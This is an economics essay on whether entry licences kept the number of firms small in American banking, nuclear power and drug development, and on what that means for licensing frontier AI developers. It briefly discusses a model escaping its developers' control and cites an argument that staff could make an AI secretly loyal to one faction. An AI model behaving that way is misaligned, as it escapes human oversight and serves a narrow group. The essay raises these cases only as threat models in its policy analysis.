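# Whether licensing in nuclear power, banking and pharmaceuticals kept the number of firms small, and what that implies for frontier AI

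## What entry licences are, and why the number of AI developers matters

An entry licence is a government permission that a firm needs to operate or sell in an industry. In the United States, a bank needs a charter to take deposits, a power company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and a drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine. Economists have long argued about whether such permissions keep the number of firms small, or whether costs, technology, demand and mergers would have done so anyway.

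The argument now bears on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. American policy on licensing them is unsettled. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that an executive order of June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework that followed voluntary in name only.

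People care about the number of AI developers for opposite reasons. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies supported slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents (the firms already in the industry) and their profits. These critics would consider it harmful for a licence to shut out newcomers, but some people who fear a catastrophic failure of AI would consider it a benefit.

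### The case for few developers, and its assumptions

Their reasoning is a piece of elementary probability. Suppose that each developer has a probability p of making a fatal mistake, such as losing control of a model that goes on to cause a catastrophe. One developer avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p, and n developers all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them fails is therefore

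1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 2 percent, the risk is about 6 percent with three developers and about 33 percent with twenty. Other values of p give the following risks.

| Number of developers | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |

The values of p are invented, and nobody knows the real one. But the table shows that making each developer safer can reduce the overall risk as much as having fewer developers. Starting from twenty developers at 2 percent each, a regulator could bring the overall risk down to 18 percent by halving either the number of developers or the risk from each one. A licence might do either, so someone can support licensing for safety reasons without wanting fewer firms.

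The formula also rests on three doubtful assumptions. One is that the risks are independent. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models by similar methods, so they may well fail for the same reason. If they all shared a single cause of failure, the risk would be 2 percent whether there were three developers or twenty. If they shared only some causes, the risk for twenty would be between 2 and 33 percent.

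The calculation also assumes one attempt per developer. The exponent is the number of attempts, so three developers that each make seven dangerous training runs count as 21 attempts. At 2 percent per attempt, the risk is 35 percent, slightly higher than for twenty developers with one attempt each. Closing most of the industry would therefore do little to reduce the risk if the remaining developers took over the others' chips and carried on at the same pace.

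Economists have focused most on the assumption of equal care, because p may depend on n. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first. When more firms split the same pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

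Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates this racing effect from the simple effect of numbers. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. Gan first holds the danger of the whole industry constant at any given common speed, so that adding a lab does not in itself add danger. The risk still rises, because each lab bears a smaller share of the danger that its own speed creates and has one more rival from which to win the commercial prize. Two labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. Three labs spend 50 percent, and the probability is 75 percent. With four or five labs, the probability is 81 percent.

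These percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 75 percent for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used it as an input. The direction of the effect is more useful, though it also needs qualifying. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, as in the simple formula, labs may race less hard once there are more than three. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which cover one to five labs.

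Firms can also take more care when the danger is greater. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, two firms watch each other's progress and share the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. Both race when the risk is low, but permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high enough, because each firm does better by holding back. Rivals may also make each other safer. A developer that finds a reliable way to control its models can publish it, which lowers p for everyone else, and competitors have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems.

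The opposite worry is that having too few developers would concentrate power. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single Western project would carry a higher risk of a coup than several would. A single project would have no rival with both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct, and little commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Its staff could also more easily make the AI secretly loyal to one person or faction. Forethought tentatively judges that centralization would do more harm than good, but stresses its uncertainty. The comparison is much less informative about a fall from twenty developers to five, which would still leave rivals in place.

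The number of developers also affects the regulator's workload. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that pre-market approval is more feasible when there are fewer producers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, makes the same point, saying that when there are few developers, inspectors have fewer inspections to carry out and can do each one faster and better. So the number of firms affects how well a licence works, as well as being affected by it.

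### Firm, plant and product

The three industries all have entry licences, but the government grants its permission to different things.

In banking, the licence applies to the firm. A charter creates the bank as a legal body and allows it to take deposits. In the early American republic, a founder had to obtain a charter from the state legislature, often for one specific location, and the states drew a good part of their revenue from banks (Kroszner and Strahan 2014, *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry*). Congress chartered a national institution, the First Bank of the United States, in 1791. During the 1830s and 1840s, a number of states passed "free banking" laws, which encouraged more banks to open. In 1863 Congress created a federal charter alongside the state ones, and founders have been able to choose between the two ever since.

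The Banking Act of 1935 made it harder to start a bank. Congress had set up federal deposit insurance two years earlier, and the Act required federal officials to consider a new bank's capital, management and earnings prospects before insuring it, as well as the "convenience and needs" of the community. That last criterion brought a form of needs test into federal banking law. Under a needs test, the regulator grants a licence only if it judges that the market needs another firm, so it can turn down an applicant that is honest, competent and well funded.

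A reactor licence covers a particular reactor at a particular site and the company that will operate it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and run reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. Under the original procedure, a company needed a permit to build each plant and then a licence to operate it, even if it already ran other reactors.

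Drug law works by product approval. A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each new drug it sells, but not to set up in business. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after a waiting period unless the agency objected. In 1962 Congress also required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked, and to wait for the agency's approval before selling it.

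Carpenter defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a firm run experiments before marketing a product, then uses the results to decide whether the product may be sold. This is a much stronger barrier than the fee or form that many governments require from anyone who opens a business. Most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments, so the system can deter small companies even though it rejects products rather than companies.

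The categories sometimes overlap. From 1902, for example, American vaccine makers needed an establishment licence, which covered both the producer and its premises. A licence for frontier AI could likewise apply to the developer, the data centre or each model, and these options might affect the number of developers differently.

### What "the number of firms" can mean

The number of firms at a given date is a stock. It grows when firms enter and shrinks when they exit, by closing or merging into another firm. The entry rate is the number of firms that open in a year divided by the number that existed the year before. If an industry has 1,000 firms, and 20 open while 50 close or merge, its entry rate is 2 percent and its stock falls to 970.

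An entry licence directly affects how many new firms open, but its effect on the total number of firms can take a long time to appear. If a government stopped all entry into an industry that loses 3 percent of its firms each year, about half of the firms would still be there 23 years later. A wave of mergers can reduce the total much faster, even if the licensing rules stay the same. A researcher who looks only at the total may therefore miss a severe restriction in its early years, or attribute a decline caused by mergers to the licence.

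The number of firms also depends on whether they are counted nationally or locally. Suppose 100 towns have three local banks each. If those 300 banks merge into three chains with a branch in every town, the national count drops from 300 to 3, but each town still has three banks. Something similar but less extreme happened in the United States. Kroszner and Strahan report that the number of banking institutions fell dramatically in the last quarter of the twentieth century, without an increase in local concentration. The number fell while governments were removing restrictions on banks.

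For frontier AI, it matters even more whether we count firms or countries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, uses a concentration index that adds up the squares of the market shares, where a monopoly scores 10,000 and twenty equal producers score 500. The production of frontier models scored around 490 in 2025 when measured by developer, and about 5,539 in 2026 when measured by the developers' nationality. The second score is roughly what two equal producers would give, because the United States and China account for nearly all production.

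Nuclear power has two kinds of firm to count. Vendors design and sell reactors. Owners, which are usually electricity suppliers, run the reactors and hold the operating licences. A country can have many owners and only a handful of vendors, and rules for owners affect vendors mostly by changing how many reactors the owners order.

Some drug companies develop new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient had not been approved in the United States before. Others sell generic versions of older drugs once the patents have run out. The first group can shrink while the second grows, and a single count of drug companies would hide both changes. As Carpenter points out, the firm that submits a drug to the regulator is not necessarily the one that discovered it, so it should not automatically be counted as the inventor.

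How to count AI developers depends on the concern. The risk formula includes every attempt at the frontier, anywhere in the world, so a national licence covers only some of them. For concentration of power, the relevant number is how many developers are under separate control. Companies that only adapt another developer's published model would add little to either count, unless their changes created new dangers.

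### The missing comparison

Explaining why an industry has few firms is harder than counting them. A licensed industry may have few firms for reasons other than the licence, so the actual number has to be compared with the counterfactual, the number there would have been without the licence. Suppose an industry has five licensed firms. If it would otherwise have had twelve, the licence reduced the number by seven, but if it would have had five anyway, the licence made no difference to the number.

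Frontier AI had few developers before it had any licence. In 2024 *Certified Safe* attributed this to the cost of training, citing projections of as much as $1 billion for a single model by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032, and argued that such costs rule out an industry with many firms. If Congress had introduced a licence that year and there were five developers a decade later, the licence might have seemed to be the cause.

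The same mistake is possible in the other direction. A licensed industry with thousands of firms might have had thousands more.

Nobody can observe how many firms an industry would have had without licensing, so researchers have to estimate it. They may compare the industry with itself in earlier years or with the same industry in a state or country with different rules, or they may build a statistical model of how many firms the market would have supported. Each of these methods can mislead. For example, the Banking Act of 1935 followed the failure of thousands of banks in the Great Depression, so a later drop in the number of new banks might reflect the law, the weak economy or investors' caution after the failures.

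Nuclear power had no period of free entry before licensing to compare against. Before 1954, federal law kept reactors and their fuel in government hands, and licences then let private companies in. Whether licensing kept the number of reactor owners small therefore depends on whether the comparison is with an open market or with the earlier government monopoly.

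## How a licence can change the number of firms

A licence can reduce the number of firms by making entry more expensive, so that fewer firms find it worthwhile, or by shutting out applicants who are willing to pay. How much the added expense matters depends on what a firm would have to spend anyway, as a simple model shows.

### A model of free entry

Suppose that identical firms sell the same product. The price falls as they sell more, following P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Each firm pays a fixed cost F to operate and c for each unit it makes. It chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, and *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) uses this version as its first example.

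A firm that sells one more unit earns P − c on it, but also lowers the price by b on all of the q units it already sells. It therefore expands until P − c = bq. With n firms each producing q, the price is a − bnq, which gives

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

Each firm then earns (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) before paying its fixed cost. New firms enter as long as these earnings cover F. Ignoring for a moment that firms come in whole numbers, entry stops when profit reaches zero:

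n + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

If a = 125, b = 1, c = 20 and F = 100, then n + 1 = 105/10 = 10.5, which leaves room for nine whole firms. Each earns 110.25 before its fixed cost, for a profit of 10.25. A tenth firm would cut each firm's earnings to about 91, less than the fixed cost of 100, so it stays out.

A licence that costs each firm L replaces F by F + L.

| Cost of the licence | Total cost of entry | Firms | Price | Profit per firm |
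|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9 | 30.5 | 10.25 |
| 1 (1% of F) | 101 | 9 | 30.5 | 9.25 |
| 100 (equal to F) | 200 | 6 | 35 | 25 |
| 300 (three times F) | 400 | 4 | 41 | 41 |

The profits in the last column exist only because the number of firms must be a whole number. In every row, one more entrant would make a loss.

The licence has no effect on the number of firms until it costs more than about 10 percent of F. Its effect depends on the ratio L/F, not L alone. In an industry with a − c = 1,050 and F = 10,000, there is again room for nine firms, and a licence costing 100 removes none of them, whereas it removed three of the nine in the smaller industry. This ratio will also matter for frontier AI, given the cost of training a model.

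Growth in demand can hide the effect of a licence. If the number of customers quadruples, b falls to a quarter of its old value, and the industry has room for 20 firms instead of nine. A licence costing 300 reduces that to nine, keeping out eleven firms. Someone who counted nine firms both before and after the licence was introduced might conclude that it had no effect.

A licence can also raise demand if buyers trust a product more once a regulator has checked it. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, a study of medical devices in the United States and the European Union, finds that without the information from required testing, risk would shut down the market. In the example, a licence that doubled the cost of entry would still leave nine firms if it also raised a − c by 41 percent.

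Firms partly choose F, which the model takes as given. Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, draws on the economist John Sutton's work to argue that firms also compete by spending on research, advertising and better products. As a market grows, this spending can grow too, so the number of firms may not rise at all. A rise in entry costs usually reduces entry by more when the same investors hold shares in several competing firms, according to Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership*.

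Society can be better off with fewer firms. In the example, the combined benefit to buyers and firms is greatest with four firms, because each extra firm takes some of its sales from rivals while spending another 100 on fixed costs. Mankiw and Whinston conclude that a licensing fee could improve matters in such a market, though they also show that variety between products can reverse the result. If each of the four firms pays a fee of 300 that the government can spend on something else, society is better off than with nine firms. If each firm instead spends the 300 on lawyers and paperwork, society is worse off than with nine, unless the process prevents some harm that the model leaves out.

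### Caps and needs tests

Suppose that, in the original example, the government instead caps the number of licences at six and gives them away. The industry then has six firms and a price of 35, as it did when the licence cost 100, but each firm makes a profit of 125 instead of 25. A seventh firm would make about 72 if the government let it in.

If the number of customers quadruples, the industry with the costly licence grows from six firms to 13, while the capped industry stays at six, however profitable entry becomes.

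A needs test falls between the two. A regulator that approves a new firm whenever the local population grows in effect sets a cap that rises with demand. If it refuses any firm that might take customers from an incumbent, the test is close to a fixed cap, because nearly every new firm takes some. A very lenient regulator may refuse nobody, and then the test's only barrier to entry is the cost of preparing the application.

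*Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) prohibits case-by-case tests that require proof of economic need or market demand for the services it covers, and it bars competitors from taking part in decisions on individual applications. But it lets governments keep numerical limits that do not discriminate by nationality, serve an overriding public interest and go no further than necessary.

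If firms can sell their licences, the gain from a cap goes to whoever held the licence first. In the example, a licence would sell for up to 125. At that price, its buyer would pay 225 in total, including the fixed cost, earn 225, and make no profit. Kay describes this in the taxi trade, where the medallion needed to run a New York yellow cab sold for about $250,000 and the driver's extra earnings went into servicing the loan. The Mercatus Center's *Taxicab Cartels Restrict Entry into Market at the Expense of Consumers* reports that medallion prices then rose by an average of 133 percent after inflation between 2007 and 2013. Recent buyers' profits could therefore show no sign of the cap, but it would still show in the price of the medallion. Nobody sells a bank charter on its own, but an investor can buy the bank that holds it and may pay extra for the charter.

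### Stigler's definition of a barrier

Economists disagree about which of these costs to call a barrier to entry. George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already in it do not. By this definition, an annual fee that every firm pays is not a barrier, and neither is an application that every firm had to complete when it started. An expensive safety test is a barrier if the government introduced it after the incumbents had set up and never made them take it, as is a higher capital requirement for new firms only.

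Oddly, a cap on the number of firms may not count as a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition. Carlton gives an example from Stigler in which the government limits an industry to 100 firms and sells the licences on an open market. Every firm pays the same price for a licence, so there is no barrier in Stigler's sense, even though the government has fixed the number of firms. Under Joe Bain's older definition, a barrier exists when prices stay above average cost without attracting new firms. Albrecht (2023) explains in *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* that this definition doesn't count the cap as a barrier either, because the price of the licence uses up the excess profit.

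A licence can greatly reduce the number of firms even if it doesn't meet Stigler's definition of a barrier to entry. In the example, every firm paid the same 100 for its licence, yet the number of firms fell from nine to six. Schmalensee (2004) makes this point with a nearly identical model in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*. The number of newcomers depends on what entry costs them, not on how much more they pay than the incumbents did. Stigler's definition is more useful for working out who gains from a licence than for predicting how many firms there will be.

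### Why price controls need closed entry

Licensed industries often have price controls too, and the two interact. Suppose the government forbids the firms in the example to charge less than 72.5, the price a monopolist would choose. The industry then earns about 2,756 before fixed costs. If entry is open, firms keep entering until one more could not cover its fixed cost. That happens at 27 firms, each making a profit of about 2. The price control has tripled the number of firms and barely changed the profit of each. If the government had also capped the number of firms at nine, each would have made a profit of about 206.

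Price controls therefore protect profits only if something also keeps newcomers out. Even then, incumbents can compete away some of the gain. American rules once capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, which made deposits cheap for the banks. But a bank could still attract depositors with longer hours, free services or a nearby branch. Existing banks would add such services until another one cost more than it brought in. If each addition costs more than the last, some of the extra profit survives. With open entry, however, new banks would enter and compete for that too.

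So an interest cap without entry controls could increase the number of banks, and lifting it could reduce the number even if licensing stayed the same. The effect would be smaller if the wasteful services drove customers to other kinds of firm. Studies of a licence therefore need to account for what else the government was regulating at the time.

### Delay and uncertainty

Even a free licence can reduce the number of firms if it takes years to obtain. Suppose a firm pays its fixed cost at the start and then waits two years for permission, and its investors could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. The delay reduces the value of its future earnings by about 17 percent. This has the same effect as raising the fixed cost by 21 percent, and reduces the number of firms in the example from nine to eight. A six-year delay would reduce the number to six firms.

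Economists can seldom observe what firms would pay to avoid waiting for a permit, but they can in the Los Angeles housing market, where landowners can get building permits before they sell a plot. In *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, Soltas and Gruber (2026) compared changes in the asking price of plots that gained permits between listings with changes for plots that did not. Developers paid 50 percent more, or $48 per square foot, for land with permits. Soltas and Gruber divide this premium into the cost of waiting and the cost of the work needed to get a permit, and find that waiting accounts for much of it at standard discount rates. The same calculation would apply to a firm waiting to open, even though a building permit is not an entry licence.

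The first firm to seek approval for a new type of medical device waits 7.2 months longer than those that follow, according to *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The study puts the cost of such a delay at 7 percent or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. In the model, a cost of that size might not remove a single firm. The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it was shorter where the regulator had published objective guidelines. This suggests that part of the delay came from applicants and officials not knowing what evidence would be enough.

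The risk of refusal can also deter firms from entering. If a firm must spend all of F before it learns the decision and has a 50 percent chance of approval, it will apply only if success would earn it at least 2F. This has the same effect on entry as a licence that costs F, even if the application is free.

Uncertainty can also make firms wait before they apply. Carlton illustrates this with a model of copper mining by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. If the future were certain, firms would enter when the copper price rose above $0.88 and leave when it fell to $0.79. When prices are unpredictable and firms cannot recover their investment, they enter only at $1.35 and leave only at $0.55. A licence that a firm cannot resell increases its loss if it enters at the wrong time. It also gives an incumbent a reason to stay in the market through bad years, since it would have to pay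 for a new licence to return.

*Duopoly Dynamics with a Barrier to Entry* (Abbring and Campbell, 2007) models a market with room for at most two firms. Raising only the second firm's entry cost reduces both entry and exit. In the paper's simulations, the average number of firms falls a good deal if changes in demand are short-lived, but hardly at all if they are persistent. The effect of the same barrier can therefore differ greatly between industries.

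### Small firms and exempt incumbents

The firms in the model are all the same size, but real licensing rules often burden some firms more than others. A compliance cost of $1 million a year is 10 percent of revenue for a firm with $10 million in sales and 0.1 percent for one with $1 billion. Such costs favour large firms and deter entry, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2024). They also encourage mergers, because two firms that combine may need only one compliance department. The number of firms can therefore fall even if the regulator never refuses a licence.

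Compliance does not always burden small firms the most, however. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the share of firms' wage bills that went on compliance work. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47 percent greater than at the smallest firms and 18 percent greater than at the largest. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three possible influences on this pattern: fixed compliance costs, rules that vary with a firm's size, and uneven enforcement. Exempting small firms may produce an industry with many small firms and a few very large ones, because growing past the threshold is expensive. These figures cover regulation in general, so they do not show how much of the burden comes from licences.

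Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2023) examined cases where the FDA made approval cheaper by relaxing its rules for some established types of medical device but not for others. More firms entered the affected markets, and new technologies increased most among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation.

Governments often exempt incumbents from a new rule, sometimes because the incumbents asked for it. Suppose the industry in the example already has nine firms when the government introduces a licence that costs newcomers 100. The licence doesn't force any of the nine out, but no newcomer enters until closures leave fewer than six. If 3 percent of the firms close each year, the number takes about 13 years to fall from nine to six. Each old firm then makes a profit of 125, while a newcomer would make 25 after paying for the licence.

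Charging the incumbents too might not speed this up. They have already paid their fixed costs, and earnings of 110 would still cover a charge of 100, so all nine could stay.

### Substitutes outside the perimeter

A licence applies only to the activities that the law defines. In banking, *Fenceposts Without a Fence* (Di Lucido and Tabor, 2023) describes a "regulatory perimeter" made up of the privileges that come with a charter and the restrictions attached to them. Firms outside the perimeter have neither the privileges nor the restrictions.

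Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that effective regulation puts firms inside the regulatory boundary at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves to the firms outside. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance* describes such a shift after the 2008 financial crisis. Reforms made banks safer, but the risk often moved to funds and markets that bank supervisors could see less clearly.

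Unlicensed firms may replace licensed ones, so that the number of licensed firms falls while buyers have as many suppliers as before. Their substitutes also take customers from the licensed firms that remain. If this reduced a − c in the example from 105 to 84, there would be room for only seven licensed firms, even if the licence cost nothing. The size of these effects depends on how good the substitutes are. A money market fund can replace a savings account for many people, but a company cannot avoid a reactor licence by building a slightly different reactor.

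### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism should leave a different pattern in the data.

| Mechanism | Entry | Exit | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence cost that all firms pay | Falls, but picks up when demand grows | May rise at first if incumbents must pay a heavy charge | About normal after the cost of the licence |
| Cap or strict needs test | Stays low even when demand grows | Low, since owners can sell the firm instead of closing it | High for the first owners, about normal for later buyers |
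| Licence cost for newcomers only | Nearly stops until enough incumbents have left | Low | Higher for incumbents than for newcomers |
| Delay and uncertainty | Falls, and may recover when the rules become clearer | Falls | Can stay high for years without attracting newcomers |
| Compliance costs that weigh on small firms | Fewer small newcomers | Small firms close or merge | Higher at large firms |
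| Substitutes outside the perimeter | Moves to unlicensed firms | Rises among licensed firms | Fall among licensed firms |

Low entry may be due to weak demand rather than a licence, but weak demand also lowers profits and makes more firms close. Low entry with high profits is therefore better evidence of a restriction, though investors may also be staying out because they expect the profits to be temporary. The most useful evidence comes from a long rise in demand, because a licence that only raises the cost of entry should then delay new firms, while one that caps their number would continue to exclude them.

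The number of applications a regulator refuses is a poor guide to how strict it is. Preparing an application costs money, so people who expect a refusal may never apply, and a strict regulator can end up rejecting almost no one. A lenient regulator may reject many applicants because weak ones think it is worth applying.

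## How many firms there were, decade by decade

Refusals show little about how strict a licence is, so researchers usually start with the number of firms. The table gives American counts for the three industries. Bank figures are from the end of the year, except the 1921 figure, which is from mid-year. A blank cell means no comparable figure exists near that date.

| Year | Commercial banks | Companies with an approved new drug | Reactor vendors |
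|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 29,788 | | |
| 1935 | 15,325 (14,125 insured) | Under 20 | |
| 1950 | 13,446 | | |
| 1960 | 13,126 | | |
| 1970 | 13,511 | | About 6 |
| 1980 | 14,434 | About 60 | |
| 1990 | 12,347 | | |
| 2000 | 8,315 | | |
| 2010 | 6,519 | About 90 (2013) | |
| 2020 | 4,375 | | 2 (2017) |
| 2025 | 3,815 | | |

### Commercial banks

The bank column joins several series. The figures for 1921 and 1935 come from the Federal Reserve's count of all commercial banks (*Number of Commercial Banks in the United States*, on the St. Louis Fed's FRED site). Later figures cover only banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Those up to 1990 are from the FDIC's *A Statistical History of the United States Banking Industry* (1997), the figure for 2000 is from an old edition of its *Statistics at a Glance*, and the rest are from the current edition. At the end of 1934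 the Federal Reserve counted 15,519 commercial banks and the FDIC 14,146, so switching from one series to the other could show a false drop of almost 1,400 banks.

The number of US commercial banks rose from 25,510 in 1914 to 29,788 in 1921. Totals above 30,000 for 1921, such as the 30,419 in FRED's *All Banks in the United States*, also include savings banks. By the middle of 1933 only 13,949 commercial banks were left. Almost 3,900, more than a fifth of the industry, had disappeared in the previous six months.

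Most of this fall was probably due to failures, but mergers may have mattered more than one of the standard figures implies. *The banking situation in the United States, 1921–33* (2009) reports that 15,348 banks suspended operations or merged, and that 14,808 of these suspended, which leaves only 540 mergers. But 15,348 is also exactly the difference between the Federal Reserve's counts for mid-1921 and the end of 1933, so it appears to be the net fall in the number of banks. New banks opened and some suspended ones reopened during those years, so there must have been more than 540 mergers for the count to fall that far. *Financial History* (2023), the magazine of the Museum of American Finance, reports that surviving banks took over many of the nearly 8,000 that closed between 1929 and 1935.

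The count recovered to about 15,500 by the end of 1934, partly because the government allowed banks it had shut in the national bank holiday of March 1933 to reopen. The country had more than 14,000 fewer banks in 1936 than in 1921, but nearly all of that loss came before Congress passed the Banking Act of 1935, which set tests for new banks. Comparing only 1921 with 1936 could therefore make the Act look responsible.

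For the next fifty years, the number of insured commercial banks stayed between 13,114 and 14,496, the peak it reached in 1984. Many banks still opened and merged during this period. In the 1950s, 763 opened and 1,416 disappeared in mergers that did not involve a failure. In the 1970s, 2,224 opened and 1,316 merged.

Meanwhile, the American population grew by about 85 percent between 1935 and 1984, so the number of banks per person fell by almost half. A cap or a strict needs test would produce this pattern, but existing banks were also opening more branches. In 1935, 94 percent of insured banks had a single office, and the industry had 3,112 branches. By 1984, only about half of the banks had a single office, and there were 41,799 branches. The number of bank offices per person therefore rose. We can't tell from the count whether regulators kept new banks out or branches had already taken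 the business.

After 1984 the number of banks fell almost every year, to 3,815 commercial banks at the end of 2025, a drop of 74 percent. The decline was very different from that of the Depression. Banking Exchange's *US Banks Continue to Decline in Number* notes that between 1984 and 2020 the industry never lost as many as 600 banks in a year, or 5 percent of the total. Mergers also did most of the work. From 1985 to 1996, the number of insured commercial banks changed as follows:

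- 1,928 new banks opened, and another 311 institutions joined by converting to a commercial bank or obtaining insurance.
- 5,689 banks disappeared in mergers that did not involve a failure.
- 1,281 banks failed.
- 235 left for other reasons.

The number of banks fell by 4,966. Failures were more common than in the previous forty years, but mergers outnumbered them by more than four to one.

When one bank buys another, the industry loses a charter, but the buyer usually takes over the loans and deposits, as the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026) explains. The offices often stay open too. The total number of bank offices rose by 20 percent between 1984 and 1996, while the number of banks fell by a third. Control of the industry became far more concentrated, with the share held by the five largest banks rising from 17.2 percent in 1993 to 48.7 percent in 2008, according to *Financial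 History*.

The number of banks also kept falling because new banks no longer replaced the ones that merged. The entry rate averaged 1.6 percent a year in the 1970s and 0.07 percent in the 2010s, when only 39 commercial banks opened in ten years. Over the same period, the share of banks that merged into others rose from 0.9 to 3.6 percent a year. The increase in mergers lowered the annual growth rate of the number of banks by 2.7 percentage points, and the drop in new banks lowered it by 1.5. By this reckoning, mergers account for roughly two thirds of the change.

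That division is only arithmetic, since mergers and openings affect each other. A merger can leave customers or staff dissatisfied, and some of them may start or support a new bank. If new banks are hard to open, fewer of the merged banks are replaced this way. Founders who hope to sell their bank to a larger one may also be more willing to start it when mergers are common.

The FDIC (2026) reported 4,238 insured institutions for the second quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026) gives 4,205 for the third. Both figures include savings institutions, which traditionally took savings deposits and lent mainly for housing, so they are comparable to the 4,336 commercial banks and savings institutions at the end of 2025, not to the 3,815 commercial banks in the table. Savings institutions have declined even faster than commercial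 banks, from 2,815 in 1990 to 521 in 2025.

These figures count bank charters, not independent owners. A holding company can own several banks, each with its own charter, so there were always fewer separately controlled banking businesses than banks. If a holding company merges its banks into one, the count falls but the number of competitors stays the same.

### Drug companies

The law licenses drugs rather than the companies that develop them, so a company can work for years without appearing in any count based on approvals. Around 2009, more than 4,300 companies were trying to develop new drugs, but only 261 organisations had won approval for at least one since 1950. Of those 261, 105 still existed, 137 had disappeared in mergers and acquisitions, and 19 had gone into liquidation.

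Mergers add to both the exits and the entries in this count. When Bristol-Myers and Squibb combined, two companies left the list and a third, Bristol-Myers Squibb, joined it. Only 32 of the 105 survivors had existed throughout the period, and the other 73 were products of mergers or acquisitions. Some entries on the list therefore come from consolidation rather than from the founding of new companies.

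*An overview of FDA-approved new molecular entities* (Kinch, Haynesworth and colleagues, 2014) provides a longer series, cataloguing new drugs from 1827 to 2013. The company counts in the table come from *New Report Reveals FDA-Approved New Molecular Entities* (Root, 2014). Fewer than 20 companies had drugs approved for sale in the United States between 1930 and 1945. The number had risen to about 60 by the 1980s and was around 90 in 2013, down from an earlier high.

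The number of companies changed little during the 2000s, but many of them were replaced. There were 118 entries and 124 exits, a net loss of six. With roughly a hundred companies in total, entries averaged more than a tenth of the total each year, and exits slightly more. Turnover in banking was far lower, even in the 1970s. A researcher who saw only the totals for the start and end of the decade might conclude that entry was almost impossible.

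Companies also became less likely to win a second approval. In another paper, summarised in *How Many Drug Companies Manage to Get Two New Drugs Approved* (Gaffney, 2014), Kinch found that 106 of 223 companies had won one. The share was 70 to 95 percent from the 1930s to the 1970s, but only 10 percent for 2001 to 2010. Kinch attributes most of the decline to acquisitions. Other companies later bought 58 percent of the 223, and a third remained independent.

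The 10 percent figure probably exaggerates the change. Companies that won a second approval typically took six to eight years to get it. Kinch was writing in 2014, so a company with a first approval in 2010 had had only about four years to win another, and some of these companies may have succeeded later. The long-run trend towards selling the company after its first success is more certain, because acquisitions had already become common among companies with much longer records.

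*2019 in Review* (Schwartz, Kraft and Kinch, 2020) uses a broader definition, counting every private organisation that contributed to the research or development of a medicine on the American market, even if a different company held the approval. By the end of 2019, 535 organisations had met this definition, but only 146 still existed and did such research. The number of active organisations had peaked at 334 in 2004, so it fell by more than half in 15 years. The industry lost 25 in 2019. Mergers and acquisitions removed 17, five became defunct, and three remained in business but showed no sign of continuing research.

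The figures may overstate this fall. The series appears to date a company's entry from its founding, but a company qualifies only after one of its medicines reaches the market. A company founded in 2010 that won its first approval in 2022 would be missing from the count for 2019. The latest figures leave out more of these young companies the longer drugs take to develop. Later editions could add some of them, but restoring the total to 334 would take a great many.

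The broader definition also explains why 146 active organisations in 2019 is higher than the "around 90" companies with approved drugs in 2013; the industry did not grow by half in six years. The 2013 list contains the companies that hold approvals, while the 2019 list also includes partners that did part of the work. The 2019 list is better for counting companies that can discover a drug, and the 2013 list is closer to the number that sell new drugs.

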